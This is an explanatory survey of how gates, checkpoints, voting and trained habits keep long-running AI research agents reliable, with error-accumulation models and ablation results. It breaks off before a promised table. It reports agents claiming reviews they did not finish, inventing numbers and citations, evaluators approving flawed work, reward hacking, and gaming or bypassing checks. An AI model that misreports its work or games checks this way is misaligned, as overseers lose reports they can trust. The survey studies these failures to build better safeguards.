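# Procedural scaffolding and trained dispositions as safeguards for long-running AI research agents

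## Research agents and the two kinds of safeguard

A research agent is a large language model (a program that generates text by predicting what comes next) running in a loop with tools such as a code interpreter and a literature search. A person gives it a research question, and it works through many steps without anyone approving each one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes any system that carries out at least one stage of research and picks its own next action within that stage. Runs can take hours or days, and many end in a finished paper. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that FARS, an automated system for machine-learning research, ran for 228 hours and produced 100 papers.

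Nobody reads every step of a long research run, so its soundness depends largely on safeguards that work without a reader. A procedural safeguard is a required step, order or check that comes from outside the model. A trained disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way that the model learned in training. Developers generally use both. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth", which layers safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring. It is harder to establish how much each layer contributes.

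### Model, scaffold and stages

The scaffold, called the "harness" in many papers, is the software around the model. It consists of the prompts, tools, memory, control flow and checks. At each step, the scaffold combines the instructions and the record so far into a text called the context, and sends it to the model. The model returns more text, which may include a request to run a script. If it does, the scaffold runs the script, adds the output to the context and calls the model again. The model can open a file or start an experiment only through the scaffold, so a check in the scaffold can stop an action that the model has already chosen.

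In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), the model supplies the reasoning, while the scaffold governs how the agent generates candidate solutions, evaluates them and picks the one to refine next. The software-repair scores collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) show that both affect performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% of tasks in one scaffold and 53.6% in another, and replacing it with Opus 4 within a single scaffold raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. Opus 4.5 reached 76.8% in a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python and 77.6% in a far richer one, so the choice of scaffold seems to have mattered less for the stronger model. However, automated tests can check whether a software repair works, and few research questions come with such a test.

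*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that works in four phases, generating ideas, running experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it. One of the three manuscripts the team submitted to a 2025 machine-learning workshop scored above the average acceptance threshold. Kong and colleagues distinguish eight stages, from idea generation to posters and slides, and point out that work also moves backwards, as when a reviewer's criticism makes a new experiment necessary. A coarser division into planning, execution, analysis and writing is usually enough for questions of reliability. Reliability depends heavily on the handovers between stages, because errors can carry over and compound. The AI Scientist writes its paper from notes and plots it made during the experiments, so a mistake in the notes can become a mistake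 in the paper.

### One requirement in four forms

Suppose a supervisor wants the agent to run the baseline on held-out data before writing the abstract. The baseline is the existing method that the agent compares with its new one. Held-out data are examples not used to build or tune either method. The order matters because an agent that writes the abstract first commits to a claim before it has the measurement.

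The easiest safeguard to add is a written rule in the prompt, but the agent can read it and still not follow it. The agent may misread "held-out" and use data on which it has already tuned its method, or the scaffold may drop the rule when it condenses a long context. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (Kim, 2026) gives a rare comparison of enforced and written rules in real computational research. Sixteen runs of one model each had a week to find the best methane-storing material in a database of 12,499 porous crystals. Eight runs worked under enforced checks, and eight received the same scientific norms only in writing. All eight runs under enforced checks repeated their headline calculation from saved inputs before reporting it, compared with one of the eight that had only written norms.

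The supervisor could instead put the requirement on a checklist for the agent to tick. But the tick is more text from the same model, which can write it without running an experiment. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents misreport their work. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, all small enough for the model to read at once, and to report the scope of the review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, and 80.4% of the reports on those incomplete reviews either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Most of these tasks are office and software work. In the one closest to research, the agent checks mathematical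 proofs.

A gate takes the decision away from the agent, because the scaffold keeps the writing stage closed until a file with the baseline's held-out results exists. In *ResearchLoop* (2026), a researcher writes each gate as a short file that lists the required artifacts, where they must appear and how to check them. The check may test only that a file exists, or it may match the file's content. The system in *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the running example. Its code rejects an experiment if no run succeeded, if the agent never loaded the dataset from disk, or if a reported number does not appear in the programs' output. The agent writes the abstract last, from the same records.

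A gate can pass a file that contains nothing of value. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), on agents in the earth sciences, reports that after a failed download some agents filled variables named like climate-model output with random numbers. The developers added a rule that stops the work when this pattern appears, and it has since been triggered in practice. A gate can also pass a real number that is attached to the wrong claim. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims in papers by research agents. They found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A check that looked only for whether a number appeared in the files accepted 87–95% of these misattributed values. OmniScientist's rule about program output is a check of this kind, although a later check also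 compares claims with recorded analyses.

Stricter gates have the opposite problem of rejecting sound claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that certified 85 claims, 78 of them correctly, but these were only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also traceable. A gate that treated every uncertified number as false would reject more sound claims than bad ones. Some designers therefore allow exceptions. The gate on research proposals in *FARS* (2026) has a circuit breaker that sends the best available draft through after repeated failures.

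Last, the requirement can be a habit, meaning that training has made the agent likely to run the baseline whether or not anyone asked. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) includes a test in which a supervisor asks the agent to change a recorded result from 0.710 to 0.85. Claude Opus 4.7 read the files, refused, left the data alone and suggested re-running the experiment. Another agent also left the data alone, but the automatic grader failed it because its refusal lacked the expected wording. Habits are weakest in situations unlike those in training, and nobody can inspect the weights to see whether a given habit is there. Training can also instil the wrong habits. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) lists six failure modes that Trehan and colleagues identified from four autonomous attempts at machine-learning papers, including a bias towards defaults from training and declaring success too early.

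### How training creates a habit

A model's weights give a probability to every possible next piece of text, and fine-tuning changes those probabilities by training an existing model further. Trainers can do this with examples, such as transcripts in which an agent runs the baseline first, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make such continuations more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each one, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also has Claude generate training material from its "constitution", a document on the values the company wants the model to have. This material includes conversations, responses and rankings of responses.

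Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that scores well, and the grader can score only what it sees. If the grader reads the finished paper but not the log, a false claim that the baseline was run gets the same reward as a true one, and the model may learn to make the claim without running the baseline. This is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the work it is meant to measure. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, warn that current reward signals may favour answers that sound complete, because faithful reporting is harder to measure.

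### Prompted, voluntary and enforced compliance

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, offer a vocabulary for these differences. They describe a policy as a function

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity, P the path of steps it has taken so far, s\* the action it proposes next, and Σ a record that the organisation keeps across all its agents. The output is the probability that the action would violate the policy. For the running example, π equals 1 if s\* writes the abstract and P contains no evaluation of the baseline on held-out data; otherwise it equals 0.

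A prompt changes the model's input, which makes paths with violations less likely. It never computes π, so nothing stops a violation once the agent proposes one. Under voluntary compliance, a check exists, but the agent has to call it and can skip it. Under enforced compliance, software sits between the agent and its tools and evaluates π before any action runs, as the gate in the running example does. A checklist that the agent ticks itself is weaker than voluntary compliance, unless ticking a box triggers a real check.

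Kaptein and colleagues argue that only enforcement gives guarantees that an outsider can verify. They concede that an agent able to execute code might bypass the check by calling a tool directly, or hide a violation inside a script that the check treats as one step. This is a central weakness for research agents because they routinely write and run scripts, and one script could both evaluate the baseline and draft the abstract. The argument is conceptual and has no experiments. Its examples are customer data and information barriers in firms. Two of the three authors work at Kyvvu, whose policy engine is the reference implementation.

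Their scheme leaves out training, but by their definitions it belongs with prompts, since it shifts the distribution over actions and evaluates nothing. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) draws the same line, calling training "probabilistic" and enforcement at the moment of action "architectural". That seems right but incomplete, because a prompt works only while it stays in the context, whereas a trained disposition stays with the model in any scaffold. Training also affects how well the other mechanisms work. If a check is voluntary, the agent's dispositions determine whether it runs the check. If a gate blocks the draft, they determine whether the agent runs the missing baseline or creates an empty file with the right name. Trainers can also score an agent's runs with the same rule that a gate enforces. A "probabilistic" safeguard might fail in half of all runs or in one in a million,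 so the label alone doesn't tell us how safe a disposition is.

### Correctness, honesty and authority

Safeguards also differ in what they protect. They can protect the correctness of the results, so that the baseline figure comes from the right model, data and metric and supports the conclusion. They can protect the honesty of the report, so that the abstract claims only what the run contains. They can also protect the limits of the agent's authority, such as a rule that it may use the held-out data only once, for the final evaluation, and may not edit the scoring script.

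An agent can meet one of these aims and miss another. Yang and colleagues note that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately, or do sound work and describe it wrongly. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of 435 reports by coding agents. Outsiders often cannot tell which has happened. Among 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

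In the materials study, fifteen of Kim's sixteen agents named the same crystal as the best in the database. The database's curators had removed the crystal's charged ions along with the solvent, leaving empty space that looked like room for methane. One agent's answer was wrong even though it reproduced the value from archived inputs, reported its calculation faithfully, and passed every enforced check.

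Authority needs separate treatment because an agent's success at a task is no evidence that it kept to its permissions. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) separates competence, whether the agent did what the user intended, from restraint, whether it kept to the permissions it had. The benchmark *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) has distinct integrity gates for unlogged access to test data, experiments that never ran, and claims that exceed their evidence. A gate that waits for a result file covers very little of this, because an agent can open the held-out data fifty times, pass the gate, and then misdescribe the result.

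### The case for each safeguard

Advocates of procedural safeguards argue that a check can work even if the model is not trustworthy. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) argues that the surrounding system should enforce safety, and supports this with 52 documented incidents from 2016 to 2026, each coded by the layer of the harness that could have prevented or mitigated it. Because every incident was coded for a harness layer, the coding cannot show how many incidents better training would have prevented. A deterministic check also gives the same result on the same inputs, and an auditor can replay it.

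The argument is stronger still for authority. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* argues that if the model's input omits the user's intent and permissions, training can teach only behavior that superficially correlates with staying within them. A scaffold can write the permissions into the prompt, which weakens that premise, but the model may still disregard them. Engineers at Anthropic used a structural safeguard, keeping access credentials out of reach of the code that Claude writes, because narrowing the credentials' permissions would have relied on a guess about what an increasingly capable model could not do with them.

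The first argument for training is that good judgment can adapt to situations that rules often fail to anticipate. Anthropic makes this point in its constitution, while granting that clear rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot. Research consists largely of such unanticipated situations. At least ten of Kim's agents recorded warning signs about the faulty crystal, such as bare copper atoms and a very low density, but took them as reasons for its excellent performance. No gate checked for missing ions. An agent with a firm habit of doubting its best result might have stopped at these signs, although no one has shown that training can make the habit that strong, and Anthropic warns of a gap between the character it aims for and the model it gets.

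Procedures also have drawbacks. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) observes that a heavily scaffolded task tests whether an agent can carry out a method, while an open one tests whether it can discover the method. Scaffolds can also become unnecessary as models improve. In a 2026 account of long software builds, an engineer at Anthropic describes each part of a harness as an assumption about what the model cannot do alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as its context filled, so the harness restarted it with a clean context. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer removed the restarts. The engineer kept a separate evaluator because agents praised their own mediocre work. In early runs the evaluator, also a Claude model, found real faults but then dismissed them and approved the work. After several rounds of prompt changes it became a useful critic, and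 when Opus 4.6 was the builder, it still caught an audio-recording button that didn't work.

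## How errors accumulate across stages and what a checkpoint changes

Suppose a research project has k stages, each stage is sound with probability p, and errors in different stages are independent. The project is sound only if every stage is, which happens with probability p^k. With p = 0.95 and k = 10, this is 0.60, so an agent that gets 95% of stages right still produces an unsound project 40% of the time.

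Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of stages at which the chance of success falls to a level s, which is ln s / ln p. For s = 0.5, an agent with p = 0.95 drops below even odds at the 14th stage, and one with p = 0.975 at the 28th. A gain of 2.5 percentage points per stage, which would be hardly visible on a short test, roughly doubles the length of project the agent can manage.

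### Adding a checkpoint

Now put a check after each stage. It catches a share d of the errors, and each caught error triggers one redo, which nobody checks. A stage ends up sound if the first attempt was sound, or if the attempt was faulty, the check caught it and the redo succeeded:

P(stage sound) = p + (1 − p)dp

The table compares this with training that halves the agent's error rate. The values of p and d are illustrative, not measured.

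| Safeguard | Chance of a faulty stage | Chance that ten stages are all sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 60% |
| Checkpoint, d = 0.3 | 3.6% | 69% |
| Training that halves errors | 2.5% | 78% |
| Checkpoint, d = 0.8 | 1.2% | 89% |
| Both training and checkpoint, d = 0.8 | 0.55% | 95% |

The checkpoint beats the training only if d exceeds 1/(2p), or about 0.53. More generally, training that removes a share r of errors has the same effect as a checkpoint with d = r/p. The model therefore gives no general reason to prefer either safeguard, but it does show why developers use both, since the checkpoint can catch errors that remain after training.

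*Mozi* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) describes a drug-discovery system designed around the argument that errors multiply across stages. The system chooses a protein to target, screens for compounds that act on it, and refines the best candidates. If the agent picks a variant of the protein that plays no part in the disease, all the later screening is wasted, however well it is done. Mozi therefore fixes the order of the steps in code, requires each stage's output to pass a quality check and match a set data format before the next stage starts, and pauses for a human expert at the most uncertain decisions.

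Cao and colleagues promise in their abstract to "completely mitigate error accumulation". In the model above, that would require a check that catches every error and a redo that always succeeds, and they give no figures for either when they set out the problem. The error in their own example would be hard for a gate to catch, because the wrong variant is a real protein with a valid database entry and would pass a format check. The human expert seems more likely to catch it.

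### False alarms, cost and acting on a warning

A check also flags some sound work. Let f be the share of sound stages that it flags, and suppose the agent redoes those as well. A few of them come out worse, and the formula becomes

P(stage sound) = p + p(1 − p)(d − f)

The check's effect on the success rate depends only on the difference between d, the share of faulty stages it flags, and f, the share of sound stages it flags. A check that flags 30% of both adds nothing. With d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the ten-stage project succeeds 84% of the time, compared with 89% if there are no false alarms. False alarms have a larger effect on the amount of rework. Because sound stages greatly outnumber faulty ones, about 70% of the flags are false, and the agent redoes 1.35 stages per project on average instead of 0.4.

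If a check takes a fifth as much work as a stage, the project takes 13.35 stages' worth of work instead of 10. That is 15.8 stages' worth per sound project, compared with 16.7 without checks. Once a check takes more than about 28% as much work as a stage, the unchecked agent does less work per sound project. But this comparison understates the benefit of checks, because without them nobody knows which four projects in ten to throw away.

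In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) use the same formula for a check followed by one retry, and count the text generated for both against a fixed limit. A check therefore has to prevent more errors than the agent would have avoided by using the same amount of text to think longer in the first place.

Catching an error requires both noticing it and acting on it. If a check detects a share n of errors and the agent acts on a share a of those, the share caught is d = na. A reviewer that notices every error therefore gives d = 0.5 if the agent acts on only half of its warnings, which is slightly worse than the training in the table. Annotated research runs show that agents do continue past flaws they have recorded themselves, and the evaluator at Anthropic likewise found real faults and then approved the work. A gate raises a because the work cannot continue until something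 changes, but that change may be only a file that satisfies the gate.

Many scaffolds let the agent retry until its work passes the gate, which gives faulty work more chances to be accepted. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that a gate which wrongly accepts a faulty attempt with probability α will accept at least one of m faulty attempts with probability 1 − (1 − α)^m. If α is 0.2, an agent that cannot do the stage has an 89% chance of passing within ten attempts. A report that the work passed its gate is therefore less informative without the number of attempts the agent had. The true probability may be higher, since the agent learns from each rejection what the gate checks for. The paper suggests measuring whether α rises from one attempt to the next.

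### When errors are related

Some projects are harder than others, but the p^k model uses the same p for all of them. Suppose half are easy, with p = 1, and half are hard, with p = 0.9. The average is still 0.95, but 67% of projects come out sound instead of 60%, because more of the errors fall in projects that already have one. For an agent without checks, correlation between stages therefore makes the simple model too pessimistic.

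It has the opposite effect on the checkpoint, which relies on the second attempt being independent of the first. An agent that misread "held-out" the first time may well misread it again. Anchan and Sen therefore use a separate failure rate for retries that follow a failed attempt. If this rate is 50% instead of 5%, the checkpoint with d = 0.8 raises the project's chance of success to only 74%, and the training that halves errors becomes more effective than the checkpoint.

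Later stages can also correct errors from earlier ones, as when an agent rechecks its data after a strange result. If later work corrects half of all errors before the paper is finished, the project succeeds 78% of the time without any checkpoint. One way to study how often agents do this is to look at how success falls as tasks get longer.

### Does the risk change as the work goes on?

The research organisation METR measures how often agents complete tasks that take people from seconds to many hours. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a single number per agent describes the results on 170 such tasks reasonably well. His model uses the hazard rate, the chance that an agent that has not yet failed will fail in the next moment. If this rate is constant, each agent has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of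 success. This is the same formula as p^k, with minutes of human work in place of stages.

The constant-hazard model predicts that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Human success rates fell more slowly than the model predicts as tasks got longer, perhaps because people correct their failed subtasks, or only because the data mixed people of different ability.

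In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind about the constant-hazard model. A more flexible curve, fitted to METR's data, suggested that the hazard falls during a task for every model, though less steeply than for humans. If so, an agent that had completed the early stages of a long project would be more reliable in the later ones. But the tasks that agents complete 99% of the time are probably shorter than the constant-hazard model implied, and two curves that fit the data about equally well give lengths for these tasks that differ by a factor of 20.

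Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves cannot settle the matter. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. The curve therefore flattens as if the hazard were falling, even when the hazard within each task is constant. (Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.)

Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. Two successes are less likely than the one long success if the hazard falls during the work, because the second half of the long task is then easier, and more likely if the hazard rises. Zhao found no clear sign of a falling hazard for any model in METR's records. In the older of two data releases, the runs suggested a rising hazard for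 the five strongest models. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

These results depend on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A rising hazard might also mean only that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need to complete them. METR's tasks include machine-learning work, so they are fairly close to research, but all of them are scored automatically. Still, given this evidence, a supervisor has little reason to watch a project less closely after its early stages go well.

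### Agents that see their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues measured errors turn by turn in a task that only required carrying out a plan. The model has a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. In each turn it receives one word and adds that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

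Accuracy on single turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Errors in the history evidently made new errors more likely, and using a larger model did not help.

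Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have directed the models towards getting the task right and away from continuing the pattern in front of them, or that removing the models' earlier reasoning from the context may have helped. If the second explanation is right, the scaffold was partly responsible. A scaffold that showed only the most recent turns also helped models without this training, though it works here because the running total contains everything the model needs. Prompting models to recheck earlier answers helped less. It improved some models' results at first but filled up their context, and the reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

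Keeping a running total is very different from doing research. The researchers also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks, and judged that between 20% and 48% of them resembled this pattern of errors leading to more errors. They caution that such judgments are subjective.

In the p^k model, the effect makes no difference by itself, because the first error has already made the project fail. It matters once errors can be repaired, including when the agent redoes failed work. If the scaffold leaves the failed attempt in the context, the second attempt may be worse than the first. Deleting the failed attempt avoids this but also removes whatever the agent learned from it.

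Anchan and Sen studied an agent that reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. They compared one long run with a chain of agents that each handle five transactions and pass on a summary. Starting afresh from a summary loses information, but long contexts cause mistakes. After measuring both effects separately, they predicted that the chain would do better on ledgers of more than about ten transactions. It did better at all three lengths they tried, which were 20, 50 and 100 transactions. A checkpoint that also serves as a fresh start might therefore help a long project even if it catches no errors, as long as the summary keeps what later stages need. In research, it's hard to know in advance what they will need.

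### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case of splitting and checking. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a wrong move. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. Each call gave the model only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. For every move, the system kept sampling answers until one had come up three more times than any other.

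If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with each other, then a lead of m votes picks the right one with probability

p^m / (p^m + (1 − p)^m)

An unchecked agent that makes one error in 1,000 answers has practically no chance of completing a million steps without a mistake. Requiring an answer to lead by three votes at each step cuts the error rate to about one in a billion, and the whole run succeeds 99.9% of the time. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks would need few extra votes per step.

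*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) attributes the result to the combination of tiny steps and cross-checking. Sinha and colleagues tried majority voting on their running totals and saw only marginal gains, probably because all their votes came from a model looking at the same long history, whereas MAKER gave every vote a short, clean context.

Errors were partly correlated even in this uniform puzzle. The first two votes on a move were both wrong far more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, which tended to appear when the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate can cause a long task to fail.

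The method may not carry over to open-ended research. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and they say they tested execution, not insight. Votes also have to match exactly, which is feasible when an answer names a disk and a peg, but two sound analyses of one dataset will rarely be identical. Bigger steps make matching harder, and by the paper's formula the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per vote. In a preliminary extension, agents voted on how to split a problem as well as on the solutions. The results were promising, but the problem was multiplying large numbers, which again has one right answer.

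Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. In the materials study, fifteen of sixteen agents named the same faulty crystal, so a vote would have made the error look like a consensus. Voting removes only the errors that vary between samples. Anchan and Sen show this with a model in which, with probability ρ, all the samples are copies of a single answer. If one answer is wrong with probability ε, no number of votes can bring the error rate below ρε. For an error rate of 5% and ρ = 0.5, the floor is 2.5%, so voting can do no better than the training that halves errors. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models the same dependence with a hidden state that changes the error rate of all nine voters at once.

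A test against the outside world could distinguish a shared error from the truth, but *DIANOIA* (2026) notes that many open-ended tasks have no external verifier. Without one, the correlation between errors is also hard to measure. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) collects 174,384 votes from 28 models on claims, mathematical solutions, code and answers. The researchers knew beforehand whether each item was good or bad, which nobody knows about a new research result.

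### When one model writes both the work and the gate

Models increasingly write the code for gates. Suppose a model takes "held-out data" to mean the data on which it tuned its method. It will evaluate the baseline on the wrong data, and if it also writes the gate, the gate will check for results on that same data and pass every time.

In Anchan and Sen's model, if the agent and the checker share the cause of a failure with probability ρ, the fraction of errors caught falls from d to d(1 − ρ). With d = 0.8 and ρ = 1/3, the fraction falls to about 0.53, and the checkpoint no longer has any advantage over the training.

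Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish structural from statistical independence. In their system, the agent cannot write to the gate, and they prove that no project counts as done without a verdict from every gate. This structural independence doesn't establish statistical independence, because the gate and the agent could still make the same mistakes. The proof also doesn't cover whether a verdict was correct.

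The researchers tested their gates by planting defects in finished work. In a catalogue of their own that had already passed review, they found 47 gates that accepted work because the thing to be checked was missing. For example, a gate that checks whether a ledger balances would accept an empty one. After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 defective items. The researchers then froze the gates and planted a new kind of defect, and 14 of 60 got through, so the perfect score had shown only that the gates caught the old kinds. Their examples are ledgers, legal citations and contracts, but a gate on a paper's totals or references could fail in the same ways.

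None of this tests whether models miss the same things in their work and in their gates. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose an experiment that would, but they have not run it. One model would write defects, and the researchers would compare how many get past gates written by the same model with how many get past gates written by another. The closest evidence they cite comes from two agents working in sequence without a gate. When both were instances of one model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Using a different model for one of them weakened the correlation between their failures, but changing only the vendor did not. If gates behave similarly, a team that lets one model write the work, the gate and the test defects will overestimate d.

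## Experiments that add or remove checks in a research workflow

The most direct way to measure how many errors a check catches is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and leaves the rest unchanged. If a team runs the same agent on the same tasks with and without the check, any difference in the results comes from the check or from chance. A handful of teams have done this with agents that do research or similar work, but they measure different things. Some count claims that cite a file, some use scores from a model acting as judge, and a few use tests that the system's designers didn't write.

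### A ledger of claims outside the model

The system in *ResearchLoop* puts its gates between the evidence and the manuscript. A claim ledger, stored as a file in the project's repository, has an entry for every claim the manuscript might make. Each entry records the claim's research question, type, required evidence and status (planned, admitted, blocked, contradicted or forbidden). Only admitted claims may appear in the manuscript as results. Blocked claims stay in the ledger so that whoever plans the next experiment can see what failed.

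The required evidence depends on the kind of claim. A claim about the system's design needs only a specification file and a ledger entry. A claim that a method works needs records of controlled runs, a file that fixes the baseline, and an audit. A program checks the required files and admits the claim if they pass.

A capable model could keep such a list in its own context, but the paper gives three reasons not to rely on this. The agent that makes a claim could also rewrite the record of it, because both are in the same conversation. The record could disappear when the conversation ends, or shrink to a summary that leaves out the blocked claims. And an internal list has no history of who changed a claim's status, when, and on what evidence. These arguments are sensible, but the paper doesn't test them, since none of its experiments compares an external ledger with one the model keeps in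 its context.

The controlled study has 16 tasks from software-engineering research, such as finding the cause of a slowdown or reconciling conflicting experiments. The agent receives a folder of logs, tables and configuration files and writes a report, so the study covers the analysis and writing stages of a project but not the experiments. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, did each task three times under the full protocol and under five comparison conditions. Two were an unstructured prompt and a prompt that laid out the work as a sequence of steps. The other three each removed one component of the protocol: the evidence gate, a later audit gate, or the file that ties every task to a research question.

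A script then classified each claim in the reports as supported or unsupported. The full protocol lowered the share of unsupported claims by 8.4 percentage points compared with the unstructured prompt, a relative reduction of 63%, implying a fall from about 13% to 5%. The step-by-step prompt did no better than the unstructured one. But when the researchers compared the conditions task by task, the p-value was about 0.08, so chance remains a possible explanation. Their test treated the two sets of results as unrelated, although both came from the same 16 tasks, and a paired test might have given a clearer answer.

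The share of unsupported claims rose by 5.4 points without the evidence gate, 5.8 without the audit gate, and 3.4 without the link to research questions. These add up to 14.6 points, far more than the whole protocol's advantage over the unstructured prompt, so either the components depend on one another or the estimates are noisy. An earlier version of the study, with 225 runs, found that the evidence gate had no effect on the quality of claims. The paper calls this a properly powered negative result but doesn't explain why the later study came out differently. After the null result, the researchers corrected an error that had made the script count introductory sentences as unsupported claims. The error had mostly affected reports written without the gate, so correcting it should have made the gate look less useful rather than more.

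### What the audit counted

The script marks a claim as supported if it refers directly to a file, table, metric or computation in the folder, and as unsupported if there is no such reference or the file doesn't exist. It never checks whether the file supports the claim. It would therefore mark a misreading of the right log as supported and a correct conclusion without a reference as unsupported. The protocol requires agents to attach evidence to their claims, and the audit rewards them for doing so, so the study partly measures whether the agents followed the protocol's format.

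The full protocol also produced fewer claims, and deletion alone could account for the whole improvement. If an agent makes 100 claims, of which 13 are unsupported, deleting nine of the 13 lowers the unsupported share to 4.4%. Deleting such claims makes a report more honest, which is part of the gate's purpose, but it doesn't improve the underlying analysis. An agent could also lower its unsupported share by dropping sound claims that are hard to cite.

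A second experiment avoids both problems because independent tests decide the outcome. SciCode is a benchmark of programming problems from the natural sciences, each divided into substeps. On 50 substeps from its public validation set, a coding agent passed 7 (14%) with an ordinary prompt and 24 (48%) with the protocol. Unsupported claims fell from 9.1% to 2.6%. The difference in passes is too large to dismiss, but each condition was run only once, and the reported p-value of 0.0004 was calculated as if the substeps were independent, although they come from only 15 problems. Because the experiment compares the whole protocol with no protocol, the improvement could come from the more structured instructions, with the gate contributing little.

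### Numbers that must match a record

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. While the experiments run, the system records every value they produce in a registry, with the average, the spread and the individual runs for each experimental condition. The writing agent can read the registry but can't change it. The system fills the results tables from the registry, then checks every number in the draft against it. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results section has no match, the system rejects the draft. It replaces unmatched numbers in other sections with a visible placeholder.

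The program looks for each match only within the relevant experimental condition. This improves on checks that accept a number found anywhere in the files, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed miss most misattributed values. The program might still accept a figure for the wrong metric if it comes from the right condition.

The system checks citations in a similar way. It looks up each reference in four scholarly databases, and a model then judges whether the work is relevant. Before the paper is final, the system removes any reference it classifies as invented. In an audit of 20 finished papers, Liu and colleagues found a few sentences with gaps where the system had deleted a citation but left the wording unchanged.

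To test the registry, the researchers ran the system without human involvement on ten machine-learning topics, both with and without verification. With verification, three of the ten papers scored at least 5 out of 10, the threshold for acceptance. Without it, five did, but a manual inspection found that three of those five contained values absent from any record of measurements. Excluding papers with invented values, three were acceptable with verification and two without it. Mean quality hardly changed, at 5.62 with verification and 5.48 without.

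The scores evidently didn't penalise invented results, so this experiment needed a person to compare the papers with the logs. On acceptance rate alone, the gate would look harmful. Other components had more effect on the scores. Removing a debate between model instances with assigned roles, such as a sceptic and a methodologist, lowered mean quality by 1.37 points. Without automatic repair of failed experiments, the system completed only six of the ten topics.

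For these results, the researchers ran each topic three times per configuration and kept the highest-scoring paper, which raises all the scores. The full system averaged 5.62 here, compared with 4.03 in another experiment that ran it once per topic. If invented results tend to look impressive, picking the best of three will also favour papers that contain them, and three in five would overstate how often a single run goes wrong. With ten topics, the difference between three and five acceptances could also be chance.

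The registry doesn't check whether a measured number is meaningful. One topic was a comparison of cross-validation methods, which estimate a model's accuracy by repeatedly holding out part of the data. In the fully automatic run, all eight methods returned exactly zero bias and zero variance, so the results could not distinguish the methods. An automatic check flagged the identical results, but the run continued. The paper then passed the numeric gate because the zeros were genuine measurements.

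### How much human involvement helps

Liu and colleagues also ran the ten topics with seven levels of human involvement. The table gives their results, with acceptance rates converted to numbers of papers. Mean quality is calculated from only the valid papers.

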